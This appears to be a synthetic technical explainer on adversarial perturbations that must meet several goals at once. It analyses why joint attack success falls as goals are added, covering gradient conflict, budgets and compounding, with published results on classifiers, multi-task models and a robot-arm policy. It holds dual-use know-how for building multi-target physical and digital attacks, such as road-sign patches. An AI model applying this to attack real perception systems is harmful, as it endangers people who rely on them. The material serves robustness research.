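# Adversarial perturbations with several simultaneous goals: why attack success falls as goals are added

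## What does it mean for one perturbation to have several goals?

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input that makes a machine-learning model give a wrong output. The best-known cases involve images. For example, changing a photograph's pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice can make a model that had recognised a stop sign output "speed limit" instead. Researchers have known since 2013 how to find such changes efficiently for neural networks. Designing a model that resists them and stays accurate remains an open problem, according to the taxonomy of attacks from NIST (2025), the US standards institute.

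Most attacks in the literature aim at one wrong output, but some perturbations have to meet several requirements at once, such as causing one wrong label in daylight and another at dusk, or causing errors in four different models. Each requirement on a model's output is a goal. Success usually falls as attackers add goals, but how far it falls depends on what counts as a goal and as a success, and papers differ on both.

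### Losses, budgets and targets

Given an input, a classifier computes a score for each label and outputs the label with the highest score. For example, a very small classifier might have three labels and take images with two pixels, a and b, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. "Stop" scores 2a, "yield" scores 2b, and "speed limit" always scores 0.9. An image with a = 0.6 and b = 0.5 gets 1.2 for stop, 1.0 for yield and 0.9 for speed limit, so the classifier outputs "stop".

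An attacker who wants the output "yield" needs a loss, a number that measures how far the network is from giving that output. Here the loss can be the score for stop minus the score for yield. It starts at 0.2, and the label flips once it drops below zero. The gradient of the loss measures how fast the loss changes with each pixel. It is +2 for a and −2 for b, so darkening a and brightening b both lower the loss. In a real network the gradient shifts as the image changes, so attacks proceed in many small steps. The standard method, projected gradient descent, takes a step that lowers the loss and then pulls the result back inside the permitted size of change.

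That permitted size is the budget. Without one, the problem would be trivial, because the attacker could replace the whole picture with a different one. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual choice, a limit ε on some norm of the perturbation. Under the L∞ norm, no single pixel may change by more than ε. The L2 norm limits the overall length of the change, and the L0 norm limits how many pixels change. For a patch, which is a perturbation confined to one region, the budget is an area. Some attacks limit both which pixels can change and by how much. *XSPA* (Hu, Han and colleagues, 2026) allowed changes only along two crossing diagonal lines, about 1% of the image's pixels, and capped the change at each of those pixels.

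In the toy example, the attacker can reach "yield" once each pixel may move by slightly more than 0.05. Reaching "speed limit" requires both rival scores to fall below 0.9, which means pushing a below 0.45, a change of over 0.15. With ε = 0.1, the attacker can therefore reach "yield" but not "speed limit". An attack is targeted if it aims for a particular wrong label and untargeted if any wrong label will do. An untargeted attacker can choose whichever wrong label needs the smallest change, which fits the remark in *An Epistemic Approach to the Formal Specification of Statistical Machine Learning* (2020) that untargeted attacks are easier to mount and harder to defend against.

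All of this assumes that the attacker can compute gradients, which requires full knowledge of the model (a white-box attack). A black-box attacker can only query the model, or build the perturbation on a substitute and hope that it also works on the target model.

### Where several goals come from

A classifier outputs one label per input, so no perturbation can turn a single view of the toy image into "yield" and "speed limit" together. For several goals to be compatible, something else has to vary. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness*, wrote three kinds of variation as one problem. Let δ be the perturbation and Fᵢ(δ) the loss for goal i. With K goals, the attacker looks for a δ within the budget that makes

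w₁F₁(δ) + w₂F₂(δ) + … + w_K F_K(δ)

small, where the weights w are non-negative and add up to one. The index i can run over models, over images, or over transformations of one image such as flips, crops and changes of brightness. Every term contains the same δ.

Transformations represent the conditions under which a camera might see an object. NIST gives the example of black and white stickers that misled a road-sign classifier in a range of environments. The stickers had the same kind of goal in every environment. A perturbation can also have a different target label for each condition, as with a patch whose effect depends on the colour of the light falling on it.

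When each goal concerns a different image, the attacker needs a universal perturbation, a single pattern meant to work on many inputs. Wang and colleagues applied this idea to small groups of images, dividing 10,000 test images into groups of K and seeking one perturbation for each group. Their perturbations only had to cause errors, but an attacker can also give each image its own target label.

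Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, distinguish how many models one input can fool from how few inputs it takes to fool a given share of a pool of models. They measure the second by dividing the smallest sufficient number of inputs by the number of models, so if four inputs suffice for a pool of twenty, the value is 0.2. Only the first question concerns several goals for one perturbation, because in the second the attacker can use another input for the models that are harder to fool.

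In the fourth variation, each goal concerns a different task. In *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026), one perturbation has to degrade both an object detector and a segmentation model, which labels an image pixel by pixel, and the attack maximises the sum of their two losses. When the attack targeted only one of them, the other kept most of its performance, so the second task was an additional goal. In *One Object, Multiple Lies*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2025) studied single models that perform many tasks on instruction. If the attacker wants a cat to pass for a dog, the model must write "dog" in a caption, detect a dog where the cat sits, name that region "dog", and point to the cat when asked for a dog.

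A patch with a trigger must also leave the output correct until the trigger appears. This goal is easy to overlook because meeting it looks like no attack. In the notation of *SwitchPatch* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), f(x + δ) must equal the true label y, while f(x + δ + clₖ) must equal the chosen label yₖ under condition k. A patch with N triggered labels therefore has N + 1 goals, which all share the same pixels and budget.

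### All of the goals, or any one of them

In each of these forms the attacker must meet every goal. If meeting any one goal were enough, adding goals would have the opposite effect. For example, the toy attacker with ε = 0.1 fails when only "speed limit" counts as success, but succeeds when "yield" also counts. In general, a perturbation that meets one goal on a list still meets one after the list grows, so adding goals cannot lower the best attainable any-of success. Adding goals also cannot raise the best attainable all-of success, because any perturbation that meets every goal on the longer list also meets every goal on the shorter one.

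Any-of goals are common in practice, and *Group-based Robustness* (Lin, Lucas and colleagues, 2023) builds a measure around them. In one of its scenarios, students try to open a gradebook guarded by face recognition. Impersonating any teaching assistant or professor would work, but impersonating another student would not. In another, an attacker wants traffic to brake suddenly. For a 120 km/h sign, seven misreadings would achieve this: four much lower speed limits and three signs that require drivers to stop. For a 20 km/h sign, only three would. Targeted robustness counts a single wrong label and untargeted robustness counts all of them, so neither measures the risk in these scenarios.

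Their definition covers attacks that must achieve all of several goals and attacks that need to achieve only one. The attacker's aim is a collection of sets, each containing pairs of a true label and a wanted label, and the attacker wins by achieving every pair in at least one set. In an untargeted attack, each possible error forms its own set, while a targeted attack allows only one wanted label for each true label.

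Lin and colleagues tested this on a face-recognition model that had been trained on attacked images to make it more robust. They confined the perturbations to the shape of a pair of glasses and drew groups of 10 to 50 acceptable targets from 60 identities. One attack tried each target in the group in turn and counted as successful if any attempt worked. Its success rate rose as the group grew. A second attack tried one target picked at random, and its success rate stayed about the same.

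The first attack also received more computation with every added target, which could explain its rising success. But success also rose for two other attacks by Lin and colleagues, which used a loss that any member of the group could satisfy and ran only once however large the group was. With 50 targets, they took about 16 seconds for a batch of faces, against 846 for trying every target. The guarantee holds for the best possible attack, but a particular search can do worse. On the faces, the one-run attacks achieved between 0.30 and 1.21 times the success of the exhaustive one.

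Lin and colleagues also describe burglars who need approval from K distinct members of a bank's staff to open a vault. The burglars can choose whom to impersonate, but all K impersonations must succeed. Each impersonation gets its own perturbation, though, so the goals don't share a perturbation budget.

### Three success rates

Suppose each trial in an experiment produces one perturbation and checks it against every goal. The per-goal success rate is the share of trials that meet a given goal. The average success rate is the mean of the per-goal rates. The joint success rate is the share of trials that meet every goal. The following results are invented.

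| Trial | Goal A | Goal B | Goal C | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | met | missed | met | no |
| 2 | met | met | missed | no |
| 3 | missed | met | met | no |
| 4 | met | met | missed | no |
| 5 | met | missed | met | no |
| 6 | met | met | missed | no |
| 7 | met | met | met | yes |
| 8 | missed | met | met | no |
| 9 | met | missed | met | no |
| 10 | met | met | missed | no |
| Success rate | 80% | 70% | 60% | 10% |

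The average success rate is 70% and the joint rate is 10%. The same trials would score 100% under an any-of rule, because each meets at least one goal.

The per-goal rates only bound the joint rate. The joint rate cannot exceed the lowest per-goal rate, here 60%, and it would reach that figure if every trial that missed A or B also missed C. It cannot drop below 100% minus the sum of the failure rates, here 100 − (20 + 30 + 40) = 10%. The table shows this worst case for the attacker, with the nine misses spread over nine different trials.

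Real results can differ just as widely. When Wang and colleagues sought one perturbation for each group of ten small photographs, with equal weights and a GoogLeNet classifier, they fooled the model on 59% of the images, but on every image in a group for only 0.4% of the groups. For Florence-2, one of the multi-task models that Zhao and colleagues attacked, the four per-goal rates were 76.5%, 56.5%, 84.9% and 64.9%. Their average was 70.7%, similar to that in the invented table, yet the joint rate was 47.1%, fairly close to its ceiling of 56.5%, so the misses must have been concentrated on the same images.

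The choice of rate can also reverse a ranking. On that model, an attack aimed only at captions met the caption goal 93.5% of the time, compared with 76.5% for the attack built for all four tasks, but the caption-only attack's joint rate was 21.3%. Zhao and colleagues criticise earlier cross-task work for reporting each task separately, and these results support that criticism.

A rate's name doesn't reliably show which rate a paper reports. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use "joint attack success coverage" to mean the share of models that one input fools, which is an average rate in the sense used here. In their term, "joint" refers to crafting the input against a cluster of models together.

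### What to hold fixed when comparing goal counts

A statement such as "success fell from 80% to 50% when the attacker went from two goals to four" is informative only if little else changed, starting with the perturbation budget. Carlini and colleagues treat it as a basic sanity check that a larger budget raises success, and they recommend plotting success against budget until the attack reaches 100%. Success rates for different numbers of goals can look identical when the budget is large enough for every attack to succeed or too small for any to succeed, so a curve for each number of goals is more informative than a single success rate for each.

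The number of optimisation steps is trickier to choose. Carlini and colleagues advise checking that doubling the number of iterations does not increase success. This check matters most at the highest goal count, where an unfinished search is easy to mistake for an impossible task. Using the same number of steps for every goal count also does not equalise computation, because each goal usually needs its own gradient at every step. More steps do not always help either. Zhao and colleagues saw joint success on Florence-2 occasionally drop at very high iteration counts, which they attribute to overfitting to particular tasks.

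Attack success also depends on which goals are chosen. Lin and colleagues found that the same model's robustness varied widely with the groups of labels they drew. Zhao and colleagues found that turning one animal into another was generally easier than turning furniture into electronics. A fair comparison keeps the original goals, adds new ones, and repeats this over several random draws, so that the effect of harder goals isn't mistaken for the effect of more goals. In the invented table, a study that reported goal A one day and goal C the next would record a fall of twenty points without having added a goal.

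## Why does adding a goal make an attack harder?

For the two-pixel classifier, a perturbation is a pair of numbers, the change to a and the change to b, so each perturbation is a point on a plane. With a budget of ε = 0.1, the attacker can choose any point in a small square around zero. Each goal is met in some region of the plane. The goal "yield", for example, is met wherever b ends up brighter than a and above 0.45. The attacker needs a point that lies in the square and in every goal's region.

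Jiang and colleagues describe their triggered patches in the same way, with one dimension for each pixel value. They write X_ε for the set of perturbations within the budget and Sₖ for the set that meets goal k. The acceptable perturbations are the ones that belong to all of these sets at once:

X_ε ∩ S₁ ∩ S₂ ∩ … ∩ S_N

Each new goal puts another set into this intersection. That can remove perturbations from it but can never add any.

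### What the intersection proves

Jiang and colleagues draw two theorems from this. Theorem 1 is that the set of acceptable perturbations shrinks as the number of goals increases, but the argument only shows that the set cannot grow. If the toy attacker already needs "yield" and adds the goal "anything but stop", the set stays the same, because every perturbation that produces "yield" already avoids "stop".

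By Theorem 2, the rate of success on all goals together falls as the number of goals, N, grows. As the comparison of all-of and any-of goals showed, adding goals cannot raise the best attainable joint success rate. Jiang and colleagues reach the same conclusion using the worst loss, which is the loss of the goal furthest from being met. Adding goals cannot reduce the lowest attainable value of this loss.

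The theorem allows the success rate to stay flat, fall from 90% to 89.9%, or fall to zero when a goal is added. Jiang and colleagues measured a decline on three object detectors, but its size depends on the detectors and the goals, and the theorem does not predict it. The theorem also applies only when one list of goals contains the other, so it can't be used to compare three goals with two different ones. It doesn't cover the average success rate across goals, which can rise. If an attack meets each of two goals in 60% of trials and then gains a third goal that it always meets, its average rises to 73%.

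The theorem is also about the best perturbation that exists, which a search may not find. Jiang and colleagues prove it for the worst loss, but they minimise a weighted sum of the losses, which can rank perturbations differently. Suppose a goal counts as met when its loss is below 0.5. One perturbation has losses of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, and another has 0, 0 and 0.9. Only the first meets every goal, but its losses sum to 1.2 and the second's sum to 0.9, so a search with equal weights picks the second. A search can also stop at a local optimum, a perturbation that no small change improves although a better one exists further away. An extra goal may make such failures more common, or it may happen to move the search out of a poor local optimum. Adding a goal can therefore raise the measured joint success rate, even though it cannot raise the best attainable rate.

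Shrinking the set of acceptable perturbations does not necessarily make an attack harder, because with a limited budget, success depends on how far away the nearest acceptable perturbation is, not on how many there are. A targeted attack has a smaller set to aim for than an untargeted one. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, compared the two across 192 trained networks and image sizes from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 pixels. They found that requiring a chosen label added only modestly to the L2 distortion, and that the difference narrowed as the images got larger. They also offer a geometric argument for this, but they doubt that real images satisfy its assumptions, so the measurements are the stronger evidence.

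### A lowest loss is not a success

Jiang and colleagues also try to prove that a patch with several goals is feasible. They rely on the extreme value theorem, by which a continuous function on a closed and bounded set reaches its lowest value somewhere in that set. The perturbations within a norm budget form such a set, so if the summed loss is continuous, some perturbation within the budget minimizes it.

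That is true, but the lowest loss may still be too high for the attack to succeed. For example, the toy attacker cannot reach "speed limit" with ε = 0.1. The perturbation with the lowest loss within that budget, which the theorem guarantees exists, darkens a to 0.5. This leaves the stop score at 1.0, still above the 0.9 for "speed limit".

Several goals can be impossible to achieve together even when each is easy on its own. Perdomo and Singer (2019), in *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers*, point out that for any perturbation budget, one can construct a set of classifiers that no single perturbation within the budget fools all at once. For example, suppose one classifier changes its output when a pixel gets 0.05 brighter and another when the same pixel gets 0.05 darker. An attacker with a budget of 0.1 can fool either classifier, but not both with the same perturbation.

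For local optima, Jiang and colleagues use the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which describe a point where no small permitted step gives a first-order improvement. Satisfying these conditions doesn't establish that an attack succeeds either. In the example with one pixel and two classifiers, the gradients of the two losses can be equal and opposite at the unchanged image. They then sum to zero, so the image satisfies the conditions before the attacker has changed it.

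### The smallest sufficient perturbation

One can also fix the goals and look for the smallest perturbation that meets them all, instead of fixing a budget and counting successes. *Do Deep Minds Think Alike?* (Khan, Yi and colleagues, 2020) defines attacks on several classifiers this way. Each classifier receives the same perturbed image, and the attacker chooses the label each one should output. The attacker can choose the correct label for some classifiers, so that the perturbation fools only the others.

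Khan and colleagues state that the smallest sufficient perturbation grows with the number of targeted classifiers. A perturbation that fools every classifier must lie in the intersection of the sets of perturbations that fool each one. Adding a classifier cannot enlarge this intersection, so the smallest perturbation in it cannot get smaller. In one place they say the perturbation must be strictly larger, which is too strong, because fooling two identical classifiers takes no larger a perturbation than fooling one.

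Their experiment seemed to show the opposite. They trained four networks on handwritten digits, varying only the random starting weights, and took 25 images of a zero. For each of the 15 non-empty subsets of these networks, they looked for a perturbation that made the networks in the subset output "9" while the others still output "0". Two search methods succeeded for every subset and image, and the average perturbation got smaller as the number of fooled networks rose.

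Khan and colleagues suspect that their searches had not found the smallest perturbations, which is plausible, but even perfect searches could have produced this result. In every trial, each of the four networks had a required output, either "9" or "0". The nesting argument does not apply because only the content of the goals changed, while their number stayed at four.

### The cost of each goal in a linear model

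The size of the increase depends on how the goals relate. In a linear model, where perturbing the input doesn't change any of the gradients, one can calculate it exactly.

Suppose an attack has only one goal, to move a score by a margin m, and the gradient of that score has length g. The smallest perturbation that does this points along the gradient and has an L2 norm of m/g. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) proves this for a linear classifier with two labels and also gives the version for other norms.

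Suppose there are K goals. Let gᵢ be the negative loss gradient for goal i, which points in the direction of fastest progress on that goal. To keep the algebra short, assume that every gᵢ has the same length g, every goal needs the same margin m, and every pair of directions has the same correlation r. This correlation is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, so it is 1 if they coincide, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. A perturbation δ meets every goal if gᵢ·δ ≥ m for each i.

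Let s be the sum of all K directions. Its squared length contains K terms of g² and K(K − 1) cross terms of rg², so

‖s‖² = Kg²(1 + (K − 1)r).

Adding up the K requirements gives s·δ ≥ Km. A dot product can never exceed the product of the two lengths, so ‖δ‖ must be at least Km/‖s‖. Substituting the length of s gives

‖δ‖ ≥ (m/g) × √( K / (1 + (K − 1)r) ).

A perturbation along s reaches this bound. It makes equal progress on every goal, so when its total progress is Km, it makes progress m on each. The square root is therefore the ratio of the norm needed for K goals to the norm needed for one.

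If r = 1, the factor is 1 because the same change serves every goal. If r = 0, the factor is √K. For example, two perpendicular goals might each need a different pixel brightened by 0.1. The combined change has an L2 norm of about 0.141, or √2 times 0.1. As goals are added, the factor grows faster than √K and eventually without limit if r is negative, but levels off at 1/√r if r is positive.

| Number of goals | Cost at r = 0.2 | Cost at r = 0 | Cost at r = −0.1 |
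|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.29 | 1.41 | 1.49 |
| 5 | 1.67 | 2.24 | 2.89 |
| 6 | 1.73 | 2.45 | 3.46 |
| 9 | 1.86 | 3.00 | 6.71 |
| 10 | 1.89 | 3.16 | 10.00 |
| 11 | 1.91 | 3.32 | impossible |

An attacker whose budget is three times what a single goal needs can meet nine goals at r = 0, but only five at r = −0.1. At r = 0.2 the attacker can meet any number of goals, because the perturbation required never exceeds 1/√0.2, or about 2.24, times what one goal needs. Small differences in correlation therefore matter more than the number of goals. At r = −0.1 no budget is enough for eleven goals, because the eleven directions add up to zero and a gain on some goals is always a loss on others.

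Real goals have unequal margins, so a perturbation that achieves one goal can also achieve another, even when their correlation r is well below 1. Suppose two goals have r = 0.5 and gradients of equal length. The smallest perturbation that achieves the harder goal moves the easier one half as far. If the easier goal's margin is no more than half the harder goal's, the same perturbation achieves both.

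### Gradient conflict

Two goals are in gradient conflict when their loss gradients point partly in opposite directions, so that progress on one undoes progress on the other. In the linear model, this happens when r is negative. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) computes the same cosine to compare object detectors that one painted vehicle surface has to fool.

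Perpendicular gradients are not in conflict in this sense, although papers sometimes describe them that way. In *Architecture-Agnostic Feature Synergy for Universal Defense Against Heterogeneous Generative Threats*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) add perturbations to photographs of faces so that image generators cannot edit them. They report that the gradients for two families of generator, diffusion models and generative adversarial networks, are nearly perpendicular, and that this causes "destructive interference". But a small step along one of two perpendicular gradients leaves the other loss unchanged. The attacker loses budget instead, by the factor √K. Their stated condition is also an average over images, and an average near zero could come from perpendicular gradients on every image or from strong agreement on some images and strong conflict on others.

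Averaging over all of a perturbation's pixels can also hide conflict between gradients. Liu and colleagues describe how the gradients from different detectors could oppose each other on a car's door but agree on its roof. They therefore divide the painted surface into blocks of 16 × 16 pixels and combine the gradients separately in each block.

The correlation depends on the goals as well as the models. Zhang and colleagues replaced their original losses with ones that pull each generator's internal representation of the photograph towards that of a chosen target image. They argue that the gradients then line up, because similar changes to the photograph bring every generator closer to its target. If they are right, a large drop in attack success as goals are added can result from how the attacker wrote the losses.

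Reversing a goal reverses its gradient, so goals for two models can conflict even if the models respond alike. Reversal can also make goals compatible, as in the work of Jiang and colleagues on a patch triggered by a nearby object such as a traffic cone. The patch has to raise the loss on the correct label when the cone is present and lower it when the cone is absent. Part of their sufficient condition for such a patch is that the gradients of these two losses are perpendicular or point partly in opposite directions. When the gradients point partly in opposite directions, a small step along one gradient raises that loss and lowers the other, which is what the attacker wants.

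Requiring an output to stay unchanged can make an attack harder for the same reason. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) analyzes attacks that fool one linear classifier without changing the score of a second one, which defines the true label. The perturbation has to be perpendicular to the second classifier's weights, so the attacker can use only the part of the first classifier's gradient that is also perpendicular to them. If the two sets of weights have a correlation of ρ, the L2 norm of the smallest perturbation that fools the first classifier grows by a factor of 1/√(1 − ρ²), which is about 2.3 at ρ = 0.9. Similarity between the classifiers therefore makes it harder to fool only one of them, although it would make it easier to fool both.

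This may also explain why Khan and colleagues needed smaller perturbations to fool more networks. Their loss rewarded confident predictions from every network, including those the attack was meant not to fool. Pushing one network to a confident "9" while keeping a very similar one at a confident "0" could well require a larger change than pushing both to "9".

### How much real goals agree

For different images and one model, early evidence from *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) suggests that the correlation is well above zero. If the directions that fool different images were unrelated, the best universal perturbation would be about as large as a random one. A random perturbation has to be about √d times as large as the smallest one tailored to an image, where d is the number of pixel values, because only a small part of it points in a useful direction. For the images in the study,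 that would be an L2 norm of about 20,000. The actual universal perturbations had a norm of 2,000 and still fooled a large share of the images.

The linear formula also gives √d. At most d directions can be mutually perpendicular in d dimensions, so at r = 0 the required perturbation size can grow by a factor of at most √d. The comparison is rough because a universal perturbation counts as successful without fooling every image. Still, a tenfold gap is hard to explain unless the directions for different images are substantially aligned.

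Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos (2018), in *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions*, prove that a single perturbation can fool any number of linear classifiers that correctly separate the same two-label data. The perturbation moves a data point straight towards the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two labels, and far enough beyond it to fool every classifier. Adding more such classifiers may therefore make the attack impossible at a particular perturbation budget, but never at every budget. The smallest perturbation that fools one classifier may not fool another, and the paper illustrates this with two boundaries where the shortest path across one never crosses the other.

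The result extends to classifiers trained on separate samples from the same source, where a shared direction exists with high probability for most of the data, and to certain two-layer neural networks. It does not hold in general for curved boundaries, where a direction that fools a network on one image may not fool it on another with the same label.

Conflict between goals does appear in deep networks, and Tae and Lee (2026), in *DRIFT*, measured its effect on an attack. They attacked π₀, a model that controls a robot arm by turning random noise into a movement over ten refinement steps. To make the robot fail its task, they used a patch that covered about 2% of the image from its wrist camera. They could optimise the patch to disturb only the first step, or to disturb several steps by adding up the losses for each.

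Tae and Lee measured cancellation by dividing the length of the summed gradient by the sum of the separate gradients' lengths. This survival ratio is 1 if all the gradients point the same way and 0 if they cancel completely. Under the equal lengths and correlations assumed above, it is exactly the inverse of the cost factor. They then repeated the attack with a method called PCGrad, which removes the part of each gradient that opposes another. They measured the attack's success as the share of otherwise solvable tasks that the robot failed.

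| Steps in the loss | Survival ratio, plain sum | Success, plain sum | Survival ratio, PCGrad | Success, PCGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.94 | 92% | 0.99 | 100% |
| 5 | 0.88 | 77% | 0.97 | 100% |
| 10 | 0.45 | 14.9% | 0.74 | 30.9% |

The attack on the opening step alone succeeded 99.8% of the time. The refinement steps were not fully separate goals, because the attack counted as successful whenever the task failed, however many steps the patch had disturbed. The set of successful patches was therefore the same in every row, so by the intersection argument, success should not have fallen. Adding steps instead changed the summed gradient, and so the direction of the search. The gains from PCGrad suggest that conflict between the steps' gradients caused much of the fall in success.

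Conflict may not have caused the whole drop in success. Attacking any one of the last four steps alone achieved almost nothing, so part of the gradient of the ten-step sum came from losses that did not help. It is also uncertain whether the three-step or the five-step attack works better. In another of Tae and Lee's comparisons, which averaged three runs over four sets of tasks, the five-step attack did slightly better (79.7% against 77.5%), but results varied widely between runs.

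A survival ratio of 0.45 means the attack needs about 2.2 times the perturbation budget. Whether that matters depends on how much budget the attacker has to spare. When Tae and Lee limited how far each pixel of the single-step patch could change, success was at most 8.2% for limits up to 0.05 and 97% at a limit of 0.1. Near a threshold like that, doubling the budget an attack needs can turn almost certain success into almost certain failure, but it would make little difference to an attacker whose limit is far above the threshold.

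### Where the linear model fails

In a deep network the gradients change as the perturbation grows, so a correlation measured at the original image may not hold at the edge of the budget. Two goals can agree at first and conflict later, or the reverse. Even for a single goal, a flat approximation can miss the smallest perturbation. *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) examines this problem in DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly treats the boundary between labels as flat and steps across it.

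Deep networks also lack a property that makes attacks on linear classifiers easy to find. Perdomo and Singer show that for linear classifiers, each combination of outputs corresponds to one convex region, which has no dents or gaps. If a perturbation within the budget fools a whole set of two-label linear classifiers, projected gradient descent on a suitable loss gets as close to one as desired. If no perturbation fools them all, the attacker has to choose which ones to fool. Perdomo and Singer prove that this problem is NP-hard when the number of classifiers grows with the number of dimensions, so no known method solves every case efficiently. For deep networks, the regions can have any shape, so a search may miss an acceptable perturbation even when one exists.

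The square-root formula also depends on the L2 norm. Under the L∞ norm, the correlation between gradients no longer determines how large the perturbation must be. Suppose one goal requires pixel a to be brighter by 0.1 and another requires the same of pixel b. Their gradients are perpendicular, and meeting both takes a perturbation of L∞ size 0.1, the same as for either alone. Now suppose one goal requires the changes to a and b to add up to 0.1, and the other requires the change to a minus the change to b to be 0.1. These gradients are also perpendicular. Either goal alone requires changing each pixel by 0.05, but meeting both requires changing a by 0.1, which doubles the L∞ size. Under the L2 norm, meeting both goals in either pair takes a perturbation √2 times as large as meeting one. Many attacks in the literature use L∞ budgets, and their difficulty depends on whether the goals require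 changes to the same pixels, and in which directions.

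## How much of the fall is only the arithmetic of requiring everything at once?

Joint success can fall steeply even when the goals do not interfere with one another. Suppose an attack meets each goal in 90% of trials, independently of the others. It then meets two goals together in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of trials, five in 59% and ten in 35%. In general, if an attack has K independent goals and meets each with probability p, its joint success rate is pᴷ.

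This fall is called compounding. No single goal has become harder, and the average success rate stays at 90%. With competition, the average also falls, because the goals share one perturbation and one budget and the attack meets each goal less often. Compounding magnifies the effect of competition. If average success drops from 90% to 85% by the time there are ten goals, joint success is 20% instead of 35%.

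### One perturbation for a group of images

Separating the two effects requires both rates at several goal counts. Wang and colleagues report these for universal perturbations, each found by a 20-step search and required to fool a random group of K images. The results below use equal weights and are for VGG16, a network that classified small colour photographs. Weights that shifted during the search gave higher joint rates.

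| Images per group | Average success | Joint success | Joint success if independent | Joint success if independent and average stayed at 90.76% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90.76% | 82.56% | 82.4% | 82.4% |
| 4 | 89.36% | 63.92% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| 5 | 88.74% | 55.20% | 55.0% | 61.6% |
| 10 | 85.86% | 22.40% | 21.8% | 37.9% |

The last two columns are not in the paper. They come from raising an average success rate to the power K, using the measured average in one column and a constant 90.76% in the other.

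The measured joint rate never differs by more than 0.7 points from the rate predicted by assuming independence. With 1,000 groups of ten, sampling error alone could produce a larger gap. Joint success fell by 60 points while average success fell by only five, so a reader who saw only the joint rates would greatly overestimate how much the images interfered with each other.

With the average held at 90.76%, going from two images to ten lowers the predicted joint rate by 44 points through compounding. The fall in the average, which reflects competition, then removes another 16. The split depends on the order of the calculation. If the average is lowered first, competition accounts for 9 points and compounding for 52. In the first order, the two effects are closer in size as proportions, since compounding cuts the joint rate by 54% and competition cuts what remains by 43%.

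The smallest groups had two images, so the 90.76% may already reflect some competition. If the same attack could fool every image that had a perturbation to itself, p would be 1 for a single goal, and compounding alone would predict no fall, because 1 raised to any power is 1. Competition would then cause the whole decline, and the exponent would magnify it. Attacking single images with the same budget and number of steps would show how much of the decline had already happened in groups of two.

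### Successes that cluster

By contrast, competition was strong on LeNet, a small network that classified handwritten digits. The average success rate fell from 94.78% with two images to 62.12% with four, 51.84% with five and 30.29% with ten. If the average had stayed at 94.78% and successes had been independent, attacks on groups of ten would have succeeded on all ten images 58.5% of the time, but the measured rate was 4.30%.

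Yet 4.30% is also far too high for independent successes. If successes were independent, an attack with an average success rate of 30.29% would succeed on all ten images in fewer than one group in 100,000, but it did so in 43 groups out of 1,000.

This can happen if successes cluster in certain groups. For example, suppose the attack fools each image 98% of the time in one group out of twenty and 27% of the time in the rest. The average success rate is then 31% and the joint rate is 4%, close to the measured values. Almost all the joint successes come from the easy groups.

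Easy images alone would not explain this. If each image had a fixed chance of success regardless of the others in its group, random grouping would scatter the easy images, and the joint rate would still be about pᴷ. The groups must have differed. Some may have contained images that the same change fools, such as several copies of one digit, or the search may have worked in some groups and stalled in others. The published rates don't distinguish between these explanations.

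Clustering was not typical of the eight classifiers that Wang and colleagues attacked. These are the results for groups of five, with the predictions calculated as before.

| Classifier | Images | Average success | Joint success | Joint success if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | digits | 79.11% | 38.05% | 31.0% |
| All-CNNs | digits | 80.02% | 31.25% | 32.8% |
| LeNet | digits | 51.84% | 19.15% | 3.7% |
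| LeNetV2 | digits | 50.42% | 17.05% | 3.3% |
| All-CNNs | photographs | 82.76% | 40.20% | 38.8% |
| LeNetV2 | photographs | 88.28% | 55.00% | 53.6% |
| VGG16 | photographs | 88.74% | 55.20% | 55.0% |
| GoogLeNet | photographs | 71.82% | 19.60% | 19.1% |

LeNet and GoogLeNet have almost the same joint rate, although the attack fooled GoogLeNet on 72% of images and LeNet on 52%. Budgets differed between classifiers, so the rows cannot be used to rank the classifiers by robustness. But LeNet had the largest budget of the four digit classifiers, so a small budget does not explain its low average.

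### Several goals for one image

When the goals are different models, tasks or views, every goal in a trial concerns the same image, so an easy image can help with all of them. Suppose half the images are easy, with a 90% chance of success on each goal, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. The average success rate is 50%, so the independent prediction for four goals is 6%. The actual joint rate is 33%, nearly all of it from the easy images.

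For two goals there is an exact formula. Let p₁(x) and p₂(x) be the chances of meeting each goal on input x, and suppose that for any given input the two successes are independent. Averaged over all inputs,

joint success = (average of p₁) × (average of p₂) + covariance of p₁ and p₂.

The covariance is positive if inputs that are easy for one goal tend to be easy for the other. In *DUAP*, Sun, Jin and colleagues (2026) attack voice-controlled devices with one perturbation that must mislead both a speech recogniser and a speaker recogniser. In setting up the attack, they assume that the two outcomes are independent for any given input. Even where that assumption holds, multiplying the two overall success rates can give the wrong joint rate.

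Wang and colleagues' results show the difference between the two situations. In another experiment, one perturbation had to fool a classifier on an image and on five transformed versions of it. For one classifier, the product of the six individual success rates is 37.5%, but the joint rate was 55.88%.

The gap is wider in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Task Oriented Multi-Objective Optimization* (2023), which attacked four models trained to resist attacks. With equal weights, the attack fooled each model on 47% to 49% of the images. If these successes were independent, it would have fooled all four models on 5.5% of the images, but it did so on 28.21%. Those models had different architectures, but the results were almost the same for four models of a single architecture, with average success of 48.75% and joint success of 28.17%. The clustering therefore seems more likely to come from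 some images being easier to attack than from similarity between architectures.

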